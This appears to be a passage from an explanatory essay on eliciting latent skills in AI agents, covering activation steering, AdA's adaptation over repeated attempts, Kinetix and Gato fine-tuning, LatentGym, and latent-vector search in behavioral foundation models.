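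Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity without cheese in the maze from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A tester who had only tried adding the vector might have concluded that it had nothing to do with seeking cheese.

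### Robot arms that reach for the wrong object

A robot can also have the right movements but direct them at the wrong thing. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) studied policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*. In unfamiliar arrangements, the arm often reached for the wrong object. In one scene, when told to pick up the butter, the policy took something else in all 32 attempts. Giving it more attempts would have been a very inefficient way to reveal the skill.

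These policies turn random noise into a short series of movements over several rounds of calculation. Gökmen and colleagues used existing demonstrations to find 64 small adjustments to this calculation, then measured which way each one moved the gripper. Given the position of the right object, they combined the adjustments to steer the gripper towards it without changing the policy's weights. The steered policy picked up the butter in 26 of 32 attempts.

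Steering raised the success rate of one of these policies, $\pi_{0.5}$, from 5.3% to 20.6% on 62 simulated tasks chosen because the policy did badly on them. On a real robot arm, it raised the score from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counted as half. Random adjustments of the same size gave a simulated success rate of 4.9%, so disturbing the policy at random wasn't enough.

Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering can't create new movements, because a movement with zero probability under the original policy still has zero probability afterwards. This guarantee is weak because the noise can take any value, so a policy of this type usually gives almost every movement some tiny probability.

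In a cruder but more convincing experiment, they used a simple controller to move the gripper straight towards the target, then returned control to the policy 8 centimeters away. This alone raised success on the simulated tasks to 16.7%, achieving about three-quarters of the gain from steering. The frozen policy could often finish the task once the gripper was in the right place.

However, steering supplied part of the solution in the simulated tests, because the target position came from the simulator. The original policy had to work out that position from the instruction and the images. The gains are therefore evidence of a latent ability to handle objects, but they don't show that the policy could identify the right one. Steering also hurt performance where the policy was already doing well. On tasks with reworded instructions, success fell from 96.4% to 84.1%, so testers need to keep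 both the original and steered scores.

### What a new goal cannot reveal

Changing the goal can only bring out skills that the goal language can describe. XLand's formulas describe the state of the room at a single moment, so they can't express a goal like touching the black cube and then going to the yellow floor. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) used a richer language, linear temporal logic, which can express order and time. Its method turns an instruction into a sequence of formulas, and the policy takes later formulas into account while it works on the current one. The agents could follow new instructions with no further training.

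The XLand agent might be able to do both parts of the cube-and-floor task. A tester could give it the first goal, wait until it touched the cube, and then switch to the second. The goal-change experiment suggests that this would often work, but the tester would be keeping track of the order, so success would not show that the agent could keep track of it alone.

The agent also has to connect the goal with the right behavior, which the XLand agent failed to do in Make Follow Easy. The robot policies likewise reached for the wrong object when their instructions named the right one. After such a failure, a sensible next test is to describe the same task differently, for example by giving the object's position instead of its name. If the agent then succeeds, it had at least the movements the task requires. If it fails under every description the testers can think of, it may lack the skill, or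 the testers may not have found a goal that it can connect with the skill.

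## AdA: skill that appears over repeated attempts

An agent can also improve without any change to its weights or goal, by remembering how its earlier attempts went. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, to do this. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) tested it on tasks with hidden rules, where it often failed at first and did well a few minutes later. AdA's weights stayed fixed during these tests, but on the second attempt it could use what it remembered from the first.

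### Rules the agent has to discover

AdA's world, XLand 2.0, extends the original XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers can show these rules to the player or hide them fully or partly. A typical training task requires the player to trigger one to four rules in order. It may also contain irrelevant objects, as well as dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs and make the task unsolvable for the rest of the attempt.

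In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. Combining the right objects creates the cube, while combining the wrong ones destroys objects the player needs. Both rules are hidden. In one example, AdA combined the wrong objects on its first attempt and scored 0. On its second attempt, 20 seconds later, it found the solution and scored 13. On its third, it repeated the solution more efficiently and scored 16.

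### How AdA learned to use its attempts

Bauer and colleagues trained AdA as follows:

1. AdA got between one and six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. After every attempt the world went back to its starting state, but AdA kept its memory until it moved on to another series of attempts.
2. At each step, AdA received its latest reward and action as inputs, along with the camera image, the goal and any visible rules. Unlike the original XLand agent, it could therefore notice directly when something had worked.
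3. A transformer, a type of network that can look back over a stored sequence and pick out the relevant parts, served as the memory. It covered about 1,800 steps, or six attempts of the maximum length.
4. The training algorithm counted the reward from all the attempts, so information found in an early attempt could pay off in later ones.
5. A curriculum kept an archive of 1,000 tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. It chose tasks where AdA's predictions of its own reward were still poor on the last attempt. Poor predictions on early attempts did not count, because they are normal while an agent is exploring.

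For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned partly by imitating a smaller agent that had already received similar training. The single-player version had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion.

The resulting policy is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ contains all the agent's observations, actions and rewards since its first attempt at the task. The function $\pi$ is the same on the thirteenth attempt as on the first, but $h_t$ is much longer.

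The agent's ability to adapt depended heavily on its type of memory. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary recurrent network of the same size, the agent did not adapt. Adding an attention mechanism to the recurrent network recovered most of the lost performance.

### From the first attempt to the thirteenth

The main test used 1,000 held-out tasks. Since some tasks offer more reward than others, the score for attempt $k$ was

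$S_k = R_k / R_{\text{tuned}}$

Here $R_k$ is the reward AdA earned on that attempt, and $R_{\text{tuned}}$ is the highest reward that a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks earned in one attempt. A score of 1 means that AdA matched the fine-tuned copy's best attempt, which may still fall short of perfect play.

| | First attempt | Thirteenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
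| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The bottom row means that AdA scored at least 0.04 on 80% of the tasks at first, and at least 0.61 on 80% of them by the end. It earned some reward on 88% of tasks on the first attempt, so on many of them it was doing something right but not yet well.

AdA did no worse on first attempts than a baseline agent that had only ever had one attempt per task, so being trained for a series of attempts does not seem to explain its poor start. AdA also does not seem to have sacrificed early reward to explore, because its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether its inputs indicated one attempt or eight.

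Memory is the obvious explanation for the later scores, because if AdA's memory had been wiped before every attempt, each one would in effect have been a first attempt. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares agents with and without long-term memory in a task where they had to find a key and then a door. Agents with it reached the door about 15% of the time on their first attempt and more than 80% of the time on their ninth. Agents without it stayed near their first-attempt rate.

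### Why a perfect agent would also fail at first

The full version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a held-out task called 3 Spheres Jumbled. Only one of three spheres creates the goal object when picked up. The player doesn't know which one, and has time to reach only one sphere per attempt.

Suppose an agent moves flawlessly and never forgets anything. On its first attempt it can only guess, so it succeeds one time in three. If it guessed wrong, it tries a different sphere next time, which raises its chance of success on the second attempt to

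$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$

By the third attempt, the agent always succeeds. An agent that moved just as well but had no memory would succeed only by chance, one time in three, however often it tried. A first-attempt test would give both agents the same score, even though only the one with memory can solve the task reliably.

The perfect agent has an elicitation gap of 67 percentage points because it was missing a fact, not because it had a hidden skill at picking up spheres. One way to tell a missing fact from a missing skill is to reveal the rules and see whether the agent then succeeds on its first attempt. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *XLand-100B*, using a simplified grid version of XLand. They trained an agent on 65,000 tasks with the goal and rules as inputs, and it did quite well on new tasks zero-shot. They then hid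 the goal and rules to prevent immediate success, because they needed recordings of agents improving gradually.

Robots can face the same problem. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot policy had to put a power adapter on either a green plate or a yellow one, and the instruction did not say which. Its training data included demonstrations with both plates. Its success rate rose after the first attempt, once it had seen whether that attempt earned a reward. The rate rose gradually, although one clear result should be enough to identify the correct plate. The policy may have made imperfect use of what it remembered, or it may sometimes have failed to place the adapter properly.

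### The comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues gave 30 hand-designed tasks to 100 people, who had first practiced the controls and the rules of XLand on 23 other tasks. People would remember a task from one test to the next, so each person was tested on a given task only once, with a fixed number of attempts between one and eight.

AdA and the human players both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the players did. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because some players reported lag, which may have lowered the human scores. In Spacer Tool, touching either of two objects destroys it, so the player must use a third object to push them together. People solved this task, but AdA did not. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation with visible rules, while people couldn't, probably because the task required very precise handling of objects.

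The "human timescale" in the title refers only to adaptation during the test. AdA's 100 billion training steps would take more than 400 years at normal speed.

### What a demonstration added

A demonstration can save an agent some of its early attempts. To test this, Bauer and colleagues let a fine-tuned copy of AdA control the avatar during the first attempt while the original AdA received the observations and stored them in memory, and then the original took over. It had never seen an expert demonstration in training, but its median score on the 30 tasks was higher with a demonstration than without one for every number of attempts. It did not copy perfectly, and it scored below the demonstrator on the second attempt.

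Demonstrations worked best when there was little to remember. AdA could repeat a short route, but long routes probably did not fit in its memory. In a task that required matching two colors, it triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. When a solution involved three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. In Small Workstation, AdA knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations the demonstration had not covered.

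The clearest sign of a latent skill came from a pair of navigation tasks with the same layout. In one, AdA had to go left to a black cube, and in the other, right to a yellow cube. With few attempts, it did worse at reaching the yellow cube, apparently because it tended to go to black cubes or to objects on its left. The yellow cube was specified in the goal and visible from the starting point, so AdA had the information it needed. After one demonstration, it went to the yellow cube on the next attempt. The demonstration also showed it the route, but AdA could already follow a similar route on the other side.

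Human demonstrations produced the same pattern in a smaller test of six tasks. AdA did better than the human demonstrator on two, including the one with the yellow cube. It still failed at Spacer Tool, as did the fine-tuned copy. More attempts, a demonstration and fine-tuning all failed to bring out the skill, which is fairly good evidence that AdA did not have it.

### A skill for the task or a skill of learning?

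When AdA solves Wrong Pair Disappears on its second attempt, it uses abilities it already had, such as finding and carrying objects. It also uses something it could not have known beforehand, which is the combination that works. To learn this, it follows a procedure of trying a combination, remembering the result, avoiding what failed and repeating what worked. That procedure must already have been in the weights. I think it is the best candidate for a latent skill here, and a single short attempt is unlikely to reveal it.

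The procedure has limits. AdA was trained with at most six attempts per task, and in tests, agents trained this way improved until about the thirteenth attempt. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving over series that lasted more than half an hour. Spacer Tool exposes another limit because it requires using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in XLand. AdA seems to have learned a general way of discovering rules in worlds like XLand, but not a general ability to learn.

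### Networks that did not learn to adapt

Memory and a lot of data aren't enough to produce this kind of adaptation. Nikulin and colleagues recorded agents learning 28,876 tasks, from early attempts to competent play, and used the recordings to train other networks. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer to predict the next action in a recording. A network that does this well has to reproduce the improvement too, so it should get better at a new task as it practices.

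When trained on recordings of agents learning the simplest tasks, the network raised its average return on 1,024 unseen tasks only from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts. The recorded agents had averaged 0.915 by the end of their own training. When trained on the larger, harder dataset, the network improved faster but reached a similar level, and it did worse on tasks with more rules, even those it had trained on.

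Another method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, did not adapt even on the simplest tasks. It learns to choose the best action from a random sample of past experience, which may not show what has already happened in the current attempt. In a small test, it found a key but failed to reach the door unless an extra input indicated that it already had the key.

These networks had only 25 million weights, and Nikulin and colleagues expect better methods to perform better. The results are a reason not to assume that an agent with a memory will use it to learn.

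### Isolated tasks and related tasks

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem by having language models play ten games in a row that shared a hidden pattern. In one version, the model had to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer was always 592, 781 or 926. A player who noticed this could solve the later games in a few guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly started again from the middle of the range. In a version with a wider range, Gemini's output gave the range of the previous nine answers as 1,461 to 2,278, but its next guess was 5,365. Newer models may do better.

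Mittal and colleagues then trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on isolated games and others on the total reward from whole sequences of games. Training on isolated games made the model better at the games but generally did not teach it to improve from one to the next. In number guessing, its reward fell by 11% between the first and last games of a sequence, while the reward of the model trained on sequences rose by 75%. In Wordle, its reward fell by 61%, while the other model's rose by 11%.

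The 75% looks less impressive next to the scores themselves. The model trained on sequences scored 5.78 out of about 10. Ordinary binary search, which ignores the pattern, would score at least 8 with numbers up to 1,000 and at least 7.2 with numbers up to 10,000 under the scoring formula in *LatentGym*. The model was therefore still making basic mistakes, and some of its improvement may have come from making fewer of them.

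A further experiment suggests that the model trained on sequences of games did learn to use its experience, and that it gained more from using information better than from gathering it better. One model played the first few number-guessing games, and another received the full record and played the rest. When the sequence-trained model played the later games in place of a model trained on isolated games, the reward in those games rose by 13% to 30%. When it replaced that model in the earlier games, the reward in the later games rose by only 0.7% to 17.4%.

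To see how far this ability transfers, Mittal and colleagues trained a model on sequences from three games and tested it on a fourth. The table compares its total reward with those of the original model and a model trained on all four games.

| Game tested | Original model | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
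| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Practicing the other games produced between 2% and 25% of the gain from practicing all four. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the games it practiced, though what it learned includes ordinary skill at each game as well as the ability to adapt.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found stronger transfer in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained language models on five games, with three attempts at each puzzle, then tested them on two new games, Maze and Mastermind. Their 14-billion-parameter model, with its weights fixed during the test, did about as well as GPT-5.2, and this training worked much better than standard reinforcement learning. Mastermind is quite similar to Wordle, one of the training games, because both involve working out a hidden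 sequence from feedback. Maze is less like the training games, so improvement there is better evidence of a general ability to learn.

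## Kinetix and other generalist agents: does the pattern hold elsewhere?

XLand's source code is not public, so outside researchers can't rerun the fine-tuning experiment or add the controls it lacked. The closest open test is Kinetix, a simulated physics world from the University of Oxford. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a general agent there on random tasks, fine-tuned it on hard ones, and released the code and trained models. As in XLand, the agent often failed a task at first but learned it during fine-tuning and beat a network trained from scratch.

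### One rule for every level

A Kinetix level is a two-dimensional scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. Designers can combine these parts into a car, a robot arm, a pinball table or a pair of legs. At each step the agent sets every motor to forward, backward or off, and every thruster to on or off.

All levels have the same rule. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the green shape touches the blue shape, and −1 if the green shape touches a red one. Either event ends the attempt. Since a new agent might never bring the two shapes together by chance, there is also a small reward for progress:

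$R_t = \kappa (d_t - d_{t+1})$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the green and blue shapes at step $t$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps this reward small. Moving away from the target makes the reward negative.

The goal in Kinetix never changes, so the agent doesn't need to be told what it is. The agent also receives the position, speed and physical properties of every part, so it has no hidden rules to discover. Its failures therefore can't come from an unfamiliar goal, as they might in Make Follow Easy, or from missing information, as they might in some of AdA's tasks.

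A program generates the training levels by putting parts together at random. It discards levels that solve themselves when the agent does nothing, but many of the others are impossible. To find useful ones, Matthews and colleagues had the agent attempt 12,288 random levels, estimated its success rate $p$ on each, and picked out the 1,024 levels with the highest value of

$p(1-p)$

This is 0 when $p = 0$, 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0 again when $p = 1$. The method therefore favors levels the agent solves about half the time, and it repeats the selection regularly as the agent improves. Like XLand's filter, it skips tasks that are still too hard for the agent.

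The test set has 74 hand-designed levels in three sizes. The agents never trained on these levels, although the generator could in principle produce any of them. Zero-shot, agents trained on small levels solved most of the small test levels. Agents trained on medium levels solved a smaller share of the medium ones, and progress on large levels was slow and uneven.

### Hopper and Walker

Matthews and colleagues took an agent trained for 5 billion steps on random medium levels. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each large test level and also trained a new network from scratch on each one, using five random seeds. The fine-tuned agents did better than the networks trained from scratch across the large levels overall, and much better on three of the four levels that the paper presents individually.

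Two of those levels recreate Hopper (one leg) and Walker (two legs), standard tests from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The general agent could not solve the hard versions zero-shot, but it completed them competently after fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch did not do so consistently.

The agent probably didn't already know how to walk. A medium level has at most two joints, while the standard MuJoCo hopper has three powered joints and the walker has six, so the agent had never practiced coordinating that many.

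The agent did have some general ability to move unfamiliar bodies. In another test, Matthews and colleagues put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the scene and checked whether the agent moved its body underneath. It did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, and slightly less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly generated bodies, the agent's position still tended to follow the blue shape's, but more loosely. Such an agent is likely to make some progress with a new pair of legs, and fine-tuning can build on that.

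Some of the skills needed for walking also seem to apply to other bodies. When Matthews and colleagues trained one network on all seven of their MuJoCo recreations, it learned Walker better than a network trained only on Walker. But training on other bodies isn't always enough. *Vintix II* (2026) reports Kinetix scores for a different agent, which adapts using its memory while its weights stay fixed. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert, it scored 1.0 on an easy version of Hopper from its training set, but only 0.2 on a held-out version of Walker.

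### Car-Ramp: a skill that appears 5% of the time

In the level Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap to reach its target. It must first back away to build up speed, and it loses some of the progress reward by doing so. A network trained from scratch for 1 billion steps never reached the target. A general agent trained on large random levels reached it zero-shot about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little fine-tuning.

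This is the best evidence in Kinetix of a latent skill. The physics is deterministic, so the agent's attempts differed only because it chose its actions partly at random. In about one attempt in 20, it produced a complete solution without any training on the level. A tester could have discovered this without fine-tuning. In 50 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$

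The 5% success rate also helps explain why fine-tuning worked so quickly. With $p = 0.05$, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, which is low but not zero, so the algorithm had some successes to reinforce. The untrained network had none, and the progress reward discouraged it from backing up.

Matthews and colleagues stress that fine-tuning rarely succeeds where training from scratch fails completely. It did so on only 2 of the 74 levels. The XLand experiment covered only some levels and stopped after half an hour, so it may make such cases look more common than they are.

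### A level where fine-tuning was slower

On Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the network trained from scratch. Matthews and colleagues do not explain why. The agent steered a thruster-driven body very well in the test with the unreachable target, so it wasn't generally bad with thrusters. Unlike the untrained network, it may have had to unlearn a habit that usually works on random levels, such as heading straight for the blue shape, to get around the obstacles.

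Long, varied training might also make a network slower to specialize. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row. In their grid world, agents given moderately varied sets raised their success rate from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the last. Agents given the most varied sets started each new set near their previous level but were still at about 81% at the end. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix. The comparison with Thruster-Large-Obstacles is loose, because these agents moved between large sets of tasks, whereas Matthews and colleagues fine-tuned on one level at a time.

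The exception shows that fine-tuning speed depends on how easily a network changes as well as on what it has already learned, so slow progress is weak evidence that an agent lacks a skill. A tester with a small budget who wanted the highest score on this level might have done better to start with a new network.

The untrained network failed on Car-Ramp because it had trouble finding rewards, but it could evidently find them on Thruster-Large-Obstacles, and there the general agent's advantage disappeared. This is only one level, but it is what we would expect if much of the advantage on other levels came from finding the first rewards sooner.

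### Gato and ten demonstrations

Imitation avoids the problem of finding rewards, because every demonstration already contains a solution. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) used imitation to train Gato, an early generalist agent from DeepMind. Its single network, with 1.2 billion weights, could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. It learned 604 tasks by predicting the next action in recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word.

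In one task, Gato had to use a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The researchers kept five sets of block shapes out of training. Before fine-tuning, Gato's success rate on the real arm was 24.5% with one of these sets and 66.5% with another. After fine-tuning on ten demonstrations with the new shapes, it matched the average success rate of the expert agent that had produced the demonstrations. With 100 or 1,000 demonstrations, it did better than the expert.

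Ten demonstrations contain only about three minutes of robot movement, because each attempt lasts 20 seconds. But the paper's standard fine-tuning procedure updates the weights 10,000 times, using 64 stretches of recording each time, so Gato would have trained on 640,000 stretches from those three minutes.

Even so, Gato probably had the basic skill before fine-tuning, since it had practiced stacking and already often succeeded with the new shapes. Its general training seems to have mattered less. In a simulated version of the test with smaller networks, one pretrained only on stacking did better overall than one pretrained on everything.

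Reed and colleagues then changed the task to stacking the blue block on the green one, whereas all of Gato's stacking data had shown red on blue. They recorded 500 human demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated demonstrations. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while an imitation network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

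This comparison is harder to interpret. Reed and colleagues describe the other network only as a baseline that learned from the blue-on-green data, so its design may have differed from Gato's. They also don't report Gato's score on the new task before fine-tuning, which is needed to calculate an elicitation gap.

The baseline consistently moved towards the blue block and occasionally put it on the green one, but it almost never made a stable stack. It had therefore learned which blocks to use but lacked the precision to stack them. Gato had plenty of practice at stacking, though none with this choice of blocks. Fine-tuning most likely redirected Gato's existing handling skill to different blocks.

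### NitroGen on unseen games

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained an agent of the same name to imitate play in 40,000 hours of internet video from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that show an image of the player's gamepad on screen, and used software to read the button presses from it. The agent takes one game frame as input, with no instructions, and outputs the next 16 actions.

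To test the agent on unseen games, the researchers left one game out of the original training, then fine-tuned the agent on a limited amount of play from that game. They did this for two games, each time comparing the agent with one trained from scratch that had the same architecture, the same data from the new game and the same computing budget for learning it. Averaged over different amounts of data, pretraining improved performance by 10% in a game viewed from above and 25% in a 3D role-playing game.

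The fine-tuned agent's largest improvement over the network trained from scratch was 52%, for combat tasks in the role-playing game with 30 hours of data. Navigation improved by 25% and tasks specific to that game by 5%. These are relative gains, so 52% could mean completing 38% of a task instead of 25%, or 76% instead of 50%. Thirty hours of play was enough to teach an untrained network most of what the fine-tuned agent could do. It achieved $1/1.52$, or about 66%, of the fine-tuned agent's score in combat and about 95% on the game-specific tasks.

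Magne and colleagues do not report a zero-shot score for either held-out game. They give scores without fine-tuning for ten games, but that agent was trained on the full dataset, which may have included the same games and even the same levels. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, tested an agent directly on unseen 3D browser games and found that it played nearly as well as people new to them. A similar test of NitroGen would have shown whether it could fight in the role-playing game before fine-tuning.

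The uneven gains still suggest that NitroGen had learned something about fighting itself, such as when to dodge. All three kinds of task came from the same game, so getting better at interpreting its images should have helped with all of them, but combat improved about ten times as much as the game-specific tasks. However, the game-specific tasks may have depended on unfamiliar mechanics, which better vision could do little to help with.

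### Faster learning without a latent skill

An agent can learn a task much faster than an untrained network without having had the skill beforehand. Suppose an untrained network needs 40 million steps to learn to recognize objects, 50 million to learn to control its body and 10 million to learn a new task. An agent that can already do the first two needs only the last 10 million. After 20 million steps of fine-tuning, the agent has mastered the task, while the untrained network may still score nothing.

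Reed and colleagues found a real example when they kept four tasks out of training and fine-tuned several versions of a smaller Gato on 1 to 1,000 demonstrations of each task. One version had been pretrained only on text and images, so it had no training on control tasks. The table compares two of the versions with a network that had no pretraining.

| Held-out task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on text and images only |
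|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Better | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Better | Worse |
| Collecting apples in order in a 3D world | Better | Better |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit | No benefit |

The version trained on text and images can't have had a latent skill at collecting apples, yet it learned the task better than the untrained network. Reed and colleagues suggest that its experience with images helped it interpret the fairly natural-looking 3D scenes. It had no advantage in the pole and assembly tasks, which don't use images. In boxing, the untrained network seemed to do better than all the pretrained versions, perhaps because the game looks so different from the rest of the data.

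Familiarity with the controls can have a similar effect. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared 120 training setups for game-playing agents. Early training mostly improved the agents' use of the controls, which helped in many different game worlds. Later gains were limited to the worlds in the training data and similar ones. An agent that has learned how a camera responds to a mouse has a head start in a new game, even if it hasn't learned how to win.

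Evidence of a latent skill is much clearer when the weights stay fixed. Luo and colleagues also report that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17.6 on four game benchmarks when the games kept running while it chose its next action. It averaged 52.1 when the games paused for it, so it could already choose good actions, but not quickly enough.

Researchers could use Kinetix to separate the effects of general training on Walker performance from those of more specific practice. Its small levels have only one joint, so an agent trained on them would learn about gravity, collisions and motors but never have to coordinate two joints. Researchers could fine-tune both that agent and the one trained on medium levels on Walker. If both learned equally fast, practice at coordinating joints would not explain the original agent's advantage. If the agent trained on small levels learned much more slowly,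 that practice would be a plausible explanation, although medium levels also differ in other ways.

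## Behavioral foundation models: better behavior from an unchanged network

Behavioral foundation models allow a cleaner test of latent skills than fine-tuning in XLand and Kinetix or repeated attempts with AdA. Researchers freeze the policy network and change only a short vector that selects what it does, so any improvement comes from behavior the network could already produce.

### One network, a family of policies

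A behavioral foundation model controls one body, such as a simulated humanoid, in one environment. It learns a large family of policies without any task rewards. The policies share one network, and a vector $z$, often of 50 to 256 numbers, selects a single policy, written $\pi_z$. This vector is the goal specification, which in XLand was a logical formula.

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe the general recipe:

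1. The model learns to turn each state $s$ of the world into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. In one method, called HILP, the distance between the features of two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other.
2. The training algorithm picks a vector $z$ and makes up a reward from it, $\tilde r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$. This means multiplying each feature by the matching number in $z$ and adding up the results.
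3. It adjusts the policy network so that $\pi_z$ earns as much of this made-up reward as possible.
4. It repeats this for many other vectors.

The model also learns to predict the successor features of $\pi_z$, written $\psi(s, a, z)$. These are the discounted totals of each feature the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_z from then on. Weighting these totals according to a new reward and adding them up gives an estimate of how much reward the same policy would collect on the new task, without running it.

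### From a reward to a vector

A tester with a new task has a reward function $r(s)$ and needs a $z$ to go with it. The usual procedure is to take a large sample of recorded states, work out the reward of each one, and choose the $z$ whose made-up reward comes closest to the real one in squared error. The answer is

$z_r = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi r]$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recorded states. The term $\mathbb{E}[\phi r]$ measures how strongly each feature is associated with reward, and the inverse matrix corrects for features that are large or that overlap. The formula is ordinary linear regression of reward on the features. The agent then acts with $\pi_{z_r}$, and its score is the model's zero-shot performance.

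If the real reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, and training went perfectly, $\pi_{z_r}$ is the best possible policy. If the features can't express part of the reward, the regression drops that part. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) justifies using the regression anyway. For a fixed set of features, and if future rewards could be any random pattern, acting optimally for the regression's version of the reward gives the best results on average, though it can still do badly on the one task a tester cares about.

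Models differ in where the features come from. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts models that start from a fixed set of features with forward-backward models, which learn the features together with the predictions and can in theory represent any reward. In practice, forward-backward models use vectors of limited length, so they lose part of the reward too. They consistently did best in the tests reported in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022).

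### Three places and one feature

A hypothetical agent with a single feature, and so a single number for $z$, shows what can go wrong. Three places, A, B and C, appear equally often in its recorded data. The agent goes to the place where its feature times $z$ is highest and stays there.

| Place | Feature | True reward | Made-up reward, $z = 0.22$ | Made-up reward, $z = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
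| A | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

The regression gives

$z_r = \dfrac{(1)(0) + (0.5)(2) + (-1)(0.5)}{1^2 + 0.5^2 + (-1)^2} = \dfrac{0.5}{2.25} \approx 0.22$

With this value, the agent goes to A and earns 0. With any negative $z$, it would go to C and earn 0.5. No value of $z$ makes B the highest, because B's feature lies between those of A and C, so the agent never collects B's reward of 2.

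Going to C is a latent skill of this agent because the network can already do it, but the zero-shot procedure fails to select it. A tester could discover it in two attempts, one with a positive $z$ and one with a negative $z$. Going to B and staying there is an absent skill. No search over $z$ will find it, so the tester would have to retrain the agent or give it another feature.

The regression correctly minimized squared error. Its total error over the three places is 4.14, compared with 4.37 for $z = -0.1$, which earns more reward. The large reward at B, which the agent can't reach, shifted $z$ in the positive direction, and A happens to lie on that side. If the recorded data had left B out, the regression would have given $z = -0.25$ and sent the agent to C.

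### Searching for a better vector

Sikchi and colleagues tested whether real models have skills like going to C, using four models and a total of 64 tasks. Three had learned from recorded exploration. They controlled a point in a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot in 19 standard control tasks. The fourth, FB-CPR, had practiced in a simulator while its training pushed it towards human movements from motion capture. It controlled a humanoid in 45 tasks such as crawling, raising its arms and walking backwards.

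For each task, they began with the regression's vector and searched for a better one, leaving the policy network unchanged. They did this in two ways. The first, LoLA (short for Lookahead Latent Adaptation), works by direct comparison:

1. It draws several vectors at random from around the current best guess.
2. It puts the simulator into a particular state and runs the policy with one of the vectors for a fixed number of steps, typically 50 to 250. It then resets the simulator to the same state and tries the next vector.
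3. It scores each vector by the reward earned, plus the model's own estimate of what would have followed.
4. It moves the guess towards the vectors that scored better than the others.

Starting every run from the same state removes a lot of luck from the comparison. But it requires a simulator that can return to any chosen state, including one where the humanoid is halfway through a fall, because nobody can reset a real robot that way.

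ReLA, or Residual Latent Adaptation, needs no such resets. It uses the fact that the value of a policy under the true reward splits into two parts:

$Q_r^{\pi_z} = Q_{\phi^\top z_r}^{\pi_z} + Q_{r - \phi^\top z_r}^{\pi_z}$

The model can already estimate the first part, which is the value of the reward that the features capture. The second part is the value of the reward that the regression dropped. ReLA trains a small extra network to estimate the second part while the agent acts, then adjusts $z$ to increase the total. The extra network only evaluates behavior, so the policy network still doesn't change.

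The searches improved scores by 10% to 30% on the standard control tasks and by 40% to 50% on the humanoid. After only 20 episodes, LoLA had gained about 10% on the control tasks and 40% on the humanoid. It was the only method that improved steadily in every domain. ReLA's score sometimes fell at first, especially in the point maze.

Retraining all of the policy's weights worked much worse at this budget. On the humanoid, the retrained policies completely lost their existing skills within a few training steps and did not recover quickly. Retraining had to adjust millions of weights, while the searches adjusted at most a few hundred numbers.

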